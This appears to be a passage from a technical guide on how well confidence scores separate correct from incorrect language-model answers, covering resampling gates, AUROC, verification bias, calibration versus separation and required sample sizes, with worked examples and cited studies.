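When the replacement is an independent draw from the same model, *p* determines the recovery and harm rates on each question. A new draw corrects a wrong answer with probability *p* and spoils a right one with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of a recovery is (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*p*, since the first answer must be wrong, the gate must reject it and the second answer must be right. The chance of a harm is *p*(1 − *t*)(1 − *p*). Subtracting one from the other leaves:

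gain from one replacement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)

The values *r* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.2 fit this formula if *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.12 across the questions. The difference between the acceptance rates is 0.38 for the midpoint gate and 0.082 for the strict one, and multiplying each by 0.12 gives the same gains of 4.6 points and 1.0 point. The best gate for a single replacement is therefore the one with the largest *t* − *f*, which the overlap of the two curves limits to 38 percentage points. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, one replacement can add no more than 9.6 points at any threshold in the example, however the difficulty of the questions varies.

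The formula is negative only if *t* is smaller than *f*. The gate in the opening example gained five correct answers and lost nine, so either the score ranks wrong answers above right ones within questions, or the second draw is worse than the first. The second draw could be worse if, for example, the system wrote the first answer using the most likely token at each step and sampled the replacement more randomly.

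If the system keeps replacing rejected answers until one passes, it makes the same gain again on each round, but on fewer and fewer questions. These gains add up to:

gain from drawing until an answer passes = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*) / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is the gain from a single replacement multiplied by the average number of draws. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach an equivalent result in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* by measuring the shortfall from a perfect system. On the hard question, one replacement gains 3.4 points with the midpoint gate and 0.7 points with the strict gate. With unlimited draws, the midpoint gate gains 10 points and the strict gate gains 41, because the strict gate allows many more draws.

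A system can also draw two answers every time and return the one with the higher score. Dorner and colleagues' formula gives the gain as *p*(1 − *p*)(2 × AUROC − 1), with AUROC measured within the question. In the example, the gain is 6.2 points for 100 extra draws per 100 questions. The midpoint gate gains 4.6 points for 46 extra draws, which is a larger gain per extra draw.

Sethi also uses the identity to work out whether an experiment could detect a gain. A gate that never changes correct answers can improve only the questions the model first got wrong, so the number of initial errors caps the number of changes. When all changes go in one direction, a two-sided paired test needs at least six of them to reach significance at the 5% level, because five changes would all go the same way by chance 6.25% of the time. One comparison in Sethi's agent experiments had only four errors that the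 gate could correct, so even a perfect gate could not have produced a significant result.

The experiment has to be larger when a gate also causes harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the standard formula for paired yes-or-no outcomes gives about 440 questions for the midpoint gate's gain of 4.6 points and about 18,000 for the strict gate's gain of 1.0 point.

### The ceiling on resampling

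If a check accepts any incorrect answers to a question, sampling until an answer passes will sometimes return an incorrect one, however many samples the system draws. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this limit on accuracy for programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. At the time, some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests.

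The experiments used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. A program was accepted if it passed the original tests for its task, and counted as correct if it passed the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ or MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. One accepted program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

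Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. For some models, even a program that had passed was less likely to be correct than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o by resampling. These tests accepted almost every correct program, so *t* is close to 1 and only *f* causes the ceiling. Confidence scores usually do worse on both rates. The effect may differ in size beyond the short programs and human-written tests studied here, but the ceiling follows from the formula.

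Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1, each accepted wrong program a penalty, and an unanswered task a value of zero. Extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With larger penalties, it was sometimes best not to attempt the task at all. The best limit was much higher for some models, particularly when the penalty was small, and they could not explain why.

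Even when draws are free, sampling again can become harmful, because a rejection is evidence that the question is hard as well as that the answer is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. They treat 58% of tasks as easy and the rest as hard. Llama solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. Each row below covers one draw, and its probabilities apply only to tasks that have reached that draw.

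| Draw | Chance that the task is easy | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| Second | 17% | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 21% | 42% |

If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the system should draw a second time but not a third. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after the first draw. The test suite is equally strict on every draw, but by the third draw almost all the remaining tasks are hard, so a program that passes then is less likely to be correct than one that passes on the first.

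Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that *f*, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's share would be lower because it would write far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them would pass.

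Scoring each answer several times raises the ceiling only if it raises *t*/*f*. Iyengar took the majority verdict of several AI judges on answers to mathematics problems from MATH-500. Using nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so *t*/*f* fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and further verdicts on such answers mostly repeat the mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points of accuracy when the system had 64 draws.

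### When the number of draws is limited

Real systems have to stop at some point. If the system may draw up to *N* answers and gives no answer when none passes, Iyengar's formula for the probability of returning a correct answer is:

S(*N*) = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *a* = *pt* is the chance that a draw is correct and passes, and *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that a draw passes, whether right or wrong. The fraction *a*/*s* is the ceiling, and the remaining factor is the probability that at least one of the *N* draws passes. Lu and colleagues' systems instead returned the last draw when none passed, and that choice can matter more than the threshold. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly with a limit of ten draws.

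| Question | No gate, one draw | Midpoint gate | Strict gate, no answer if none passes | Strict gate, last draw returned if none passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 58% | 95% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 8.5% | 16% |

With ten draws and no fallback, the strict gate does worse on both questions than no gate at all. It has a high ceiling on the hard question, but it overtakes the midpoint gate there only after about 28 draws. Returning the last draw if none passes recovers most of the loss on the easy question, where even a rejected answer is correct 89% of the time.

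A gate with only one draw and no fallback can never raise the number of correct answers, because S(1) = *pt*, which is at most *p*. Iyengar observed this with AI agents that fix software issues in SWE-bench Verified, where a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses a threshold using a small set of graded answers, used no gate for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four attempts onwards. The formula predicts this pattern. With few draws, *t* matters most because the system mainly needs to avoid rejecting correct answers, but as draws increase it can tolerate rejecting some, and success comes to depend on the ratio *t*/*f*.

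### The shape of the ROC curve

The ROC curve, which pairs *t* with *f* at every threshold, determines what resampling can achieve. Dorner and colleagues prove that when *t* shrinks to zero along with *f*, accuracy under ever stricter thresholds approaches:

*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*)

The symbol *m* is the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom-left corner, where the gate accepts almost no answers. That slope is the likelihood ratio among the highest scores. A score can therefore rank answers well overall and still have a low ceiling if its highest scores include many wrong answers.

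For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio grows without limit as the score rises, so accuracy can in theory approach 100%, but the system will not get near that in practice. At a threshold of 1, the highest value a probability can take, accuracy on the hard question is about 75% after an average of 1,200 draws. Reaching 90% would take a threshold of 1.09 and about 77,000 draws.

The wider incorrect curve from the earlier example has a slope of zero, so the limit is also zero. The best threshold for the hard question is about 0.81, which gives 18% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.96, where *t* and *f* are equal, the system draws 44 times on average and finishes with the 10% accuracy it had at the start.

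A trial with a few draws may not show which case a developer has. At lenient thresholds, accuracy depends on the top-right corner of the ROC curve, and the curve's shape there is little guide to its shape in the bottom-left corner. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracy a developer measures up to a given number of draws, accuracy could eventually rise to 100% or fall to zero with more draws. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall, but it may stop improving immediately or keep rising to 100%.

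This happened when a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and larger models scored its answers from 0 to 10. On one problem, returning the highest-scored of one, two or three answers gave nearly the same accuracy whichever model did the scoring, but the accuracies diverged with more answers. Over the full test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good scorers when few answers were sampled, but a clear gap appeared with more.

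The same paper compares drawing until an answer passes with drawing a fixed number and returning the highest-scoring one. If the ROC curve is concave, drawing until one passes is at least as accurate for the same average number of draws, because it stops early when a good answer comes first. This advantage disappears as the number of draws grows, because both methods eventually select from the highest scores and approach the same maximum accuracy.

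### When the model is rarely right

Estimates based on average accuracy can greatly overstate how often resampling finds a correct answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the 128 MATH problems in Iyengar's data 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten draws would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. For those problems, a gate will rarely have a correct answer to select.

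Mukherjee and colleagues describe this limit by how far a sampling policy must depart from the model's own behavior. To answer the hard question correctly every time, the policy has to make correct answers ten times as likely as the model does. With the strict gate, drawing until an answer passes makes every passing answer 55 times as likely, including the wrong ones. If a developer limits how far the policy may depart from the model, loosening the limit at first widens the gap between an imperfect gate and a perfect one, because the perfect gate benefits more. Once the limit is loose enough for the perfect gate to be right every time, the gap can begin to narrow, as long as *t* is larger than *f*. Eventually the gap stops changing.

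Even the measured value of *p* may be too high. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning behind final answers that automatic grading had marked correct. They found flawed reasoning across models, benchmarks and sampling methods, and drawing more answers did not reduce it. These false positives especially affected the measure that counts a problem as solved if any of *N* draws is correct, since one lucky answer is enough. For a user who needs a valid solution, the ceiling is therefore lower than the one measured by automatic grading.

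The calculations for the hard question also assume that the gate separates right answers from wrong ones as well as it does on the easy question. A developer can check this by measuring AUROC on hard questions alone, as *Give Up to Get More* (2026) does for trained scoring models on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 20% of the time. If *t* and *f* were both 0.01 on the hard question, the strict gate would leave accuracy at 10% and need 100 draws on average, instead of reaching 51% in 55 draws. Overall accuracy on the mix of easy and hard questions would be about 66% instead of 81%. The same study found that models write longer outputs on problems they rarely solve, so the number of draws would understate the extra compute.

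## How to test whether a score separates correct from incorrect answers

The calculations so far assumed that the true and false acceptance rates were known. A developer has to estimate them from graded answers, and the test below does this in five steps. The example illustrates the arithmetic with twelve invented answers, each to a different question, but a real score would need far more. The developer has two candidate scores, A and B, and the current gate uses score A with a threshold of 0.8.

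| Answer | Grade | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 4 | Incorrect | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Correct | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 6 | Correct | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 7 | Incorrect | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 8 | Incorrect | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 9 | Correct | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 10 | Incorrect | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 11 | Incorrect | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 12 | Incorrect | 0.52 | 0.41 |

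### Step 1: grade rejected answers as well as accepted ones

The gate accepts answers 1 to 5 and rejects the other seven. If the developer grades only the accepted answers, the sample contains four correct answers and one incorrect one. The true and false acceptance rates are both 100% because the gate accepted all five, and the developer can't see that it also rejected two correct answers, 6 and 9. Grading only the accepted answers also gives a misleading AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.83 for all twelve, because the gate removed most of the low-scoring wrong answers.

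Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It also arises when they check only some of the negative cases and don't adjust for the share they checked. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a scan that flags 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the flagged patients and find disease in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 others and find disease in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But the 5 missed cases came from a tenth of the unflagged patients, so that whole group probably contains about 50. Scaling up the flagged group in the same way gives about 67 cases, so the scan catches about 67 of 117, or 57%. The same correction lowers the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged from 42% to 9%.

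For a gate, an accepted answer corresponds to a flagged patient, and correctness corresponds to disease. Uneven grading therefore makes the acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect answers look too high. The scaling works only if nothing except the score influences which answers people grade, so the developer should sample rejected answers at random rather than use the ones users complained about.

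The sample of rejected answers also has to be large enough. The gate in the opening example accepted 45 correct answers and rejected 35 answers, 15 of them correct. Suppose the developer grades every accepted answer and seven of the rejected ones. If three of the seven are correct, the estimated true acceptance rate is 75%, which is the actual rate. If two are correct, the estimate is 82%, and if four are correct, it is 69%.

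Cronin and Vickers found even larger swings when they simulated 5,000 patients with a true AUROC of 0.75 and revealed the disease status of about a tenth, mostly those with high scores. Five repetitions gave corrected AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.85, because each revealed at most four diseased patients in the lower half of the scores. The problem should be milder for a gate that rejects many correct answers, since even a modest random sample of the rejected answers will contain many correct ones.

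Developers also need to grade accepted and rejected answers by the same method. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal results had the standard follow-up test, while researchers used a different standard for the other 74. A developer would make the same mistake by having experts grade accepted answers and a text-matching program grade rejected ones.

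### Step 2: plot the two groups and count the distinct scores

The developer should next plot the scores of correct and incorrect answers on the same axis. With score A, correct answers run from 0.66 to 0.96 and incorrect ones from 0.52 to 0.88. Eight of the twelve answers lie in the range where the two groups overlap. With score B, all the correct answers lie between 0.77 and 0.93. Five of the six incorrect ones score 0.62 or less, but the sixth, answer 8, has the highest score in the sample.

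Averages can hide what a plot would show. The mean score of correct answers exceeds that of incorrect ones by 0.24 with score B and by 0.16 with score A, so score B looks better on averages alone. Averages can still be informative when they barely differ. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check whether citations are genuine. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 both had a median confidence of 0.95 for right verdicts and for wrong ones. Their mean confidence was higher for right verdicts by only 0.008 and 0.001, so a threshold is unlikely to separate many of the errors from the right verdicts.

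The number of distinct values a score takes limits the choice of thresholds. Score A has ten distinct values, so a developer can choose among ten sets of answers to accept. Even across 10,705 answers, two scores that Alves and Vermeersch obtained by prompting took only 8 and 13 distinct values.

### Step 3: compute AUROC

To compute AUROC by hand, take each correct answer and count the incorrect answers that score lower. A tie counts as half.

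| Score A of the correct answer | Incorrect answers below it | Ties | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.92 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.88 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.84 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.79 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.66 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

The credits add up to 30. Six correct and six incorrect answers make 36 pairs, so AUROC is 30/36, or 0.83. Score B has the same AUROC, but all of its missing credit comes from answer 8, which is incorrect and scores higher than all six correct answers. In the other 30 pairs, the correct answer scores higher.

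Half credit for ties matters most when a score takes only a few values. A score that is the same for every answer ties on every pair and gets 0.5, as it should, because it carries no information. Full credit for ties would give it a perfect 1.

### Step 4: read the true acceptance rate where the gate will operate

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a gate uses only one. If the gate must accept none of the six incorrect answers, a threshold just above 0.88 on score A accepts two of the six correct answers. With score B, the threshold has to be above 0.97, and the gate accepts no answers at all. If the gate may accept one of the six incorrect answers, score B is better because it accepts all six correct answers, while score A accepts five.

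Real scores with equal AUROCs can differ in this way too. Besides the predictor that uses the model's internal state, Alves and Vermeersch trained three predictors that use only the text of the question and answer. All three had an AUROC of 0.80, as did the average token log-probability. When at least 95% of accepted answers had to be correct, coverage ranged from 9.0% to 22.7% among these four scores. A fifth score, from a model called Laya that returns a probability without writing text, had an AUROC of 0.74. Its coverage was 57.3% at a target of 90% accuracy but only 0.2% at 95%, because too many of its highest-scoring answers were wrong.

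Coarse scores can also reduce how many correct answers a strict threshold accepts, with little effect on AUROC. Rounding score A to one decimal place changes its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but answers 2, 3 and 4 now all score 0.9, so a gate that must accept no incorrect answers can accept only answer 1.

### Step 5: plot error against coverage

An error–coverage curve shows how the share of accepted answers that are wrong changes as the gate accepts more answers, starting from the highest scores. The literature usually calls it a risk–coverage curve. These are some points on the curves for the two scores.

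| Answers accepted | Error rate, score A | Error rate, score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 17% | 17% |
| 7 | 29% | 14% |
| 8 | 38% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |

Answers 3 and 4 tie on score A, so no threshold on that score accepts exactly three answers. The area under the curve is the average error rate from using each answer's score in turn as the threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected error when the target coverage is picked at random. The area is 0.27 for score A and 0.38 for score B, while a perfect ranking of these answers would give 0.17.

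The AUROCs are equal but the areas differ, because a confident error raises the error rate at every coverage level. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) gives a closed-form formula for the weight of each error. When no scores tie, an error with the *r*th lowest score among *n* answers has weight 1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *r* + 1), and the area is the sum of the errors' weights divided by *n*. Among twelve answers, an error with the lowest score has weight 0.08 and one with the highest has weight 3.10. Answer 8 therefore accounts for about two thirds of score B's area. Estimates of the area are biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

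Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider that weight on confident errors excessive. They replace the error rate among accepted answers with the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. With base accuracy *b*, the area under the new curve is:

area = *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − AUROC) + (1 − *b*)²/2

Both scores get 0.167, compared with 0.25 for a random ranking and 0.125 for a perfect one. This measure is suited to comparing scores before choosing a threshold. A developer who plans to use a strict threshold has good reason to care about answer 8, and one who already knows the coverage can read the error rate at that coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the area and the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage.

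### Why good calibration does not show separation

A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for deciding which answers to accept. Half of the twelve answers are correct, so a score of 0.5 for every answer is perfectly calibrated. But every pair of answers ties, so AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold accepts either all of them or none. The same happens at any base accuracy if every answer's score equals that accuracy.

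The Brier score mixes calibration with separation. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, so lower is better. Murphy (1973) split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error. It is the average squared gap between a score and the accuracy of answers with that score. Resolution is the average squared gap between those accuracies and the base accuracy, so it is high when accuracy varies widely between scores. Uncertainty is base accuracy times one minus base accuracy, and it doesn't depend on the score.

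*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the split of the Brier score into reliability, uncertainty and resolution in two steps. Let F be the score and Y the outcome. First, the Brier score equals reliability plus E[Var(Y | F)], the variation in outcomes among answers with the same score. Second, by the law of total variance, E[Var(Y | F)] equals Var(Y) − Var(E[Y | F]), which is uncertainty minus resolution.

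Suppose a developer simplifies score A to two values, 0.9 for answers 1 to 6 and 0.6 for answers 7 to 12. The share of correct answers is 5/6 (0.833) in the first group and 1/6 (0.167) in the second.

- Reliability is half of (0.9 − 0.833)² plus half of (0.6 − 0.167)², or 0.096.
- Resolution is (0.333)², or 0.111, because both shares lie 0.333 from the base accuracy of 0.5.
- Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

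The Brier score is therefore 0.096 − 0.111 + 0.25 = 0.235. Replacing the scores 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.833 and 0.167 removes the calibration error (0.096) and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.096 | 0.111 | 0.235 | 0.83 |
| 0.833 or 0.167 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.139 | 0.83 |

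The Brier score is nearly the same for the first two rows, although only the first score is useless for a gate. When a score has many distinct values, developers usually put similar scores into bins, because otherwise each answer may form its own group. Score B has twelve distinct values, so without bins its resolution would be the maximum of 0.25 even if the scores were random. With bins, the results depend partly on how the scores are grouped.

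Alves and Vermeersch found the same pattern in real scores. The confidence that the model stated along with its answer had a small reliability error, 0.006, but a resolution of only 0.012 and an AUROC of 0.57. Their trained predictor was much worse calibrated, with a reliability error of 0.07, but its resolution was 0.064 and its AUROC was 0.88. Both had Brier scores close to that of a constant score. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast "useful" if its resolution exceeds its reliability error. The stated confidence meets that standard and the trained predictor narrowly misses it, even though the predictor is better at separating correct from incorrect answers, so the standard is a poor way to choose a score for a gate.

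Calibration error is also easier to repair. Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve. The trained predictor's reliability error fell to 0.0001 and its Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.09, but its AUROC stayed at 0.88. As with squaring the scores, a strictly increasing curve keeps the answers in the same order, so the ROC and error–coverage curves don't change either.

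Some changes that look like rescaling reorder answers. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, compares three confidence measures for models that choose among listed options. The first is the highest probability. The second rescales that probability so that an even split scores zero. With four options, a threshold of 0.7 on the first measure accepts the same answers as 0.6 on the second. The third uses entropy, and with three or more options it can rank answers differently. For example, probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 have a higher maximum than 0.60, 0.40 and 0, but the entropy measure gives them lower confidence because they are more spread out. A developer who switches to entropy needs to test the score again.

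### Separation between questions and between answers to one question

The twelve answers so far came from twelve questions. Suppose instead that answers 1 to 6 are draws for an easy question and answers 7 to 12 are draws for a hard one. No score or grade has changed, so the AUROC of score A is still 0.83.

On the easy question, the one incorrect answer scores 0.88. Two of the five correct answers score higher, one ties with it and two score lower, so AUROC is 2.5/5, or 0.5. On the hard question, the one correct answer scores 0.66. Two incorrect answers score higher, one ties and two score lower, which again gives 0.5. Score A therefore does not separate correct from incorrect answers on either question. The pooled AUROC is high, as in the earlier example with easy and hard questions, because 26 of the 36 pairs compare answers to different questions, and the correct answer scores higher in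 25 of them.

Pooled AUROC helps a developer decide which questions the model can handle, and so which answers to return and which to send to a person or a stronger model. AUROC within a question helps a developer choose among several sampled answers or decide whether a new answer is better than the original.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured both kinds of separation for five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One score was the gap in log-probability between the most likely and twentieth most likely next tokens, averaged over the response. A correct answer outscored an incorrect one 80.1% of the time when they came from different questions, but only 58.3% of the time when they came from the same question. Pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the first figure, because about 99% of the pairs joined different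 questions, so it barely reflected the weak separation within questions.

Part of that advantage came from questions a model always got right or always got wrong. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the question with the higher share of correct answers had the higher average score. The rate fell from 74.0% to 66.6% after they removed questions whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. Separation within questions varied by model, with an average AUROC of 0.67 for Qwen3-8B and 0.53 for GPT-OSS-20B.

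A developer who picks a confidence score by its calibration can end up with the wrong one for choosing among sampled answers. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) used four confidence scores to weight votes among sampled answers, with nine models and four datasets. It compared how many samples weighted and unweighted voting needed to reach the same accuracy. It measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after a simple rescaling.

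| Confidence score | Calibration error | Right answer scores higher, same question | Saving in draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability the model gives to "1" when asked if it is right | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score saved the fewest draws. Ranking the four scores by how well they separated correct from incorrect answers within each question gave the same order as ranking them by draws saved. This match would happen by chance one time in 24, so it is only modest evidence that within-question separation predicts savings in general.

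The accuracy of a weighted vote can't replace this measure, because the vote can be wrong even when the score ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five draws give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a score of 2. The wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2.

To measure how well a score separates right from wrong answers to the same question, a developer needs several graded answers per question, including some questions with both right and wrong answers. The developer also has to choose how to average across questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues count every pair of one right and one wrong answer equally, so with 30 answers per question, a question with 15 right answers contributes 225 pairs and one with 29 right answers contributes 29. Zhou and colleagues give each question with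 both right and wrong answers equal weight, which stops evenly split questions from dominating the result.

Some systems need both kinds of separation from one score. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) run several attempts at a problem in parallel, stop when any answer's score reaches a threshold, and return that answer. The score determines both when the system stops and which answer it returns, so a developer should test it for each purpose.

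### How many errors the test needs

The width of the interval around AUROC depends mostly on the smaller of the two groups. For an accurate model, that is the incorrect answers. In the earlier example of two bell curves one standard deviation apart, where AUROC is 0.76, the standard error is approximately:

0.24 × √(1/number correct + 1/number incorrect)

| Answers graded | Incorrect answers | 95% interval around AUROC |
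|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | ± 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 20 | ± 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 20 | ± 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 200 | ± 0.03 |

If the sample contains only 20 errors, grading 9,000 more correct answers barely narrows the confidence interval. The false acceptance rate also remains uncertain, as in the earlier samples of 20 incorrect answers.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports AUROC only when a model gets at least five answers right and at least five wrong. Two strong models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, made too few errors on one set of examination questions to meet that minimum. The minimum is still very low, because with five errors the formula gives an interval of at least ± 0.21, wide enough to include the AUROC of both a useless score and a very good one.

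Subsets of a large sample can have the same problem. On all 10,705 validation answers, the 95% interval for Alves and Vermeersch's trained predictor ran from 0.87 to 0.89. On the 164 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it ran from 0.53 to 0.70. A separate call that asked the model to grade the answer had an interval from 0.58 to 0.73 on the same 164 answers. The trained predictor was clearly better overall, but 164 answers are too few to show which method is better on misconceptions.

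When a sample contains several draws per question, the developer should compute the interval by resampling whole questions, as Zhou and colleagues did. Draws for the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so even a thousand draws provide little evidence about new questions if they come from only ten questions.

### Two baselines a gate should beat

A gate should beat random rejection at the same coverage. Rejecting answers at random leaves the expected accuracy of the accepted answers at the base accuracy, which is 50% in the twelve-answer sample. With score A and a threshold of 0.8, the gate accepts five answers, of which four (80%) are correct. This is weak evidence that the gate beats random rejection, because a random choice of five answers would include at least four correct ones 12% of the time. The evidence for Alves and Vermeersch's trained predictor is much stronger, because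 the predictor raised accuracy from 81% to 95% across thousands of accepted answers.

For a gate that resamples, the equivalent baseline is to resample the same number of answers, chosen at random. This comparison matters most when the second attempt uses a better method than the first, such as a larger reasoning budget. Random resampling would then also raise accuracy, so the developer should attribute only the extra gain to the score.

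The gate should also beat a rule that ignores the score and is given the same amount of computation. For a system that draws several answers, the obvious rule is a majority vote, which can be hard to beat. Taubenfeld and colleagues consider a question with two possible answers, where the model is right 60% of the time. A majority vote needs about 40 draws to reach 90% accuracy. If each correct answer carried twice the weight of an incorrect one, fewer than ten draws would be enough, but a score would have to separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question very well to provide such weights.

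In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a plain majority vote over 256 responses was right 78.7% of the time on average. Weighting each vote by the score from the last 500 tokens of the response raised that to 79.7%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose scores were worst at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, the weighted vote was right 84.9% of the time and the plain vote 85.0%.

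## Measured score distributions on graded answers

The most direct way to measure overlap is to score a model's answers, grade each as correct or incorrect, and compare the scores of the two groups. In the studies below, researchers did this without using the scores to reject or replace any answer.

### Confidence that a model states when asked

Alves and Vermeersch compared eight scores on 10,705 graded answers from gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a passage given to the model, and the rest came from TruthfulQA. A program marked a SQuAD answer correct if it contained a reference answer or closely matched one.

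Two of the scores came from prompts. One was the confidence the model stated along with its answer. The other was a judge score, a probability the same model gave in a separate call after writing a one-sentence reason. These scores had only eight and 13 distinct values, which Alves and Vermeersch call score collapse. Within each score, almost every answer also had the same value.

A confidence threshold is of very little use when right and wrong answers get similar scores. No threshold on stated confidence made the accepted answers 90% accurate. A threshold on the judge score reached 90%, but it accepted only 0.5% of the answers. It accepted the same 0.5% at accuracy targets of 95% and 97%.

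Both scores still looked well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.07. The trained predictor ranked answers far better, but its calibration error was 0.22. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found that several open models separated right answers from wrong ones well but had high calibration error. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, one model had an AUROC of 0.81 and a calibration error of 0.33.

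The table compares five of Alves and Vermeersch's scores at a threshold of 0.5. The last column is based on the earlier result that the gap between the two acceptance rates is at most one minus the overlap.

| Score | Calibration error | AUROC | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Overlap is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 0.22 | 0.88 | 76% | 18% | 42% |
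| Average token log-probability, answer only | 0.11 | 0.80 | 87% | 44% | 57% |
| Judge score | 0.07 | 0.72 | 94% | 60% | 66% |
| Laya (returns a probability without writing text) | 0.07 | 0.74 | 97% | 70% | 73% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 100% | 91% | 91% |

With stated confidence, the gate accepts 91% of the errors, so it is little better than accepting every answer. The F1 score, a common summary that combines selective accuracy with the true acceptance rate, would not show this. It is 0.90 for stated confidence, 0.84 for the trained predictor and 0.89 for accepting every answer.

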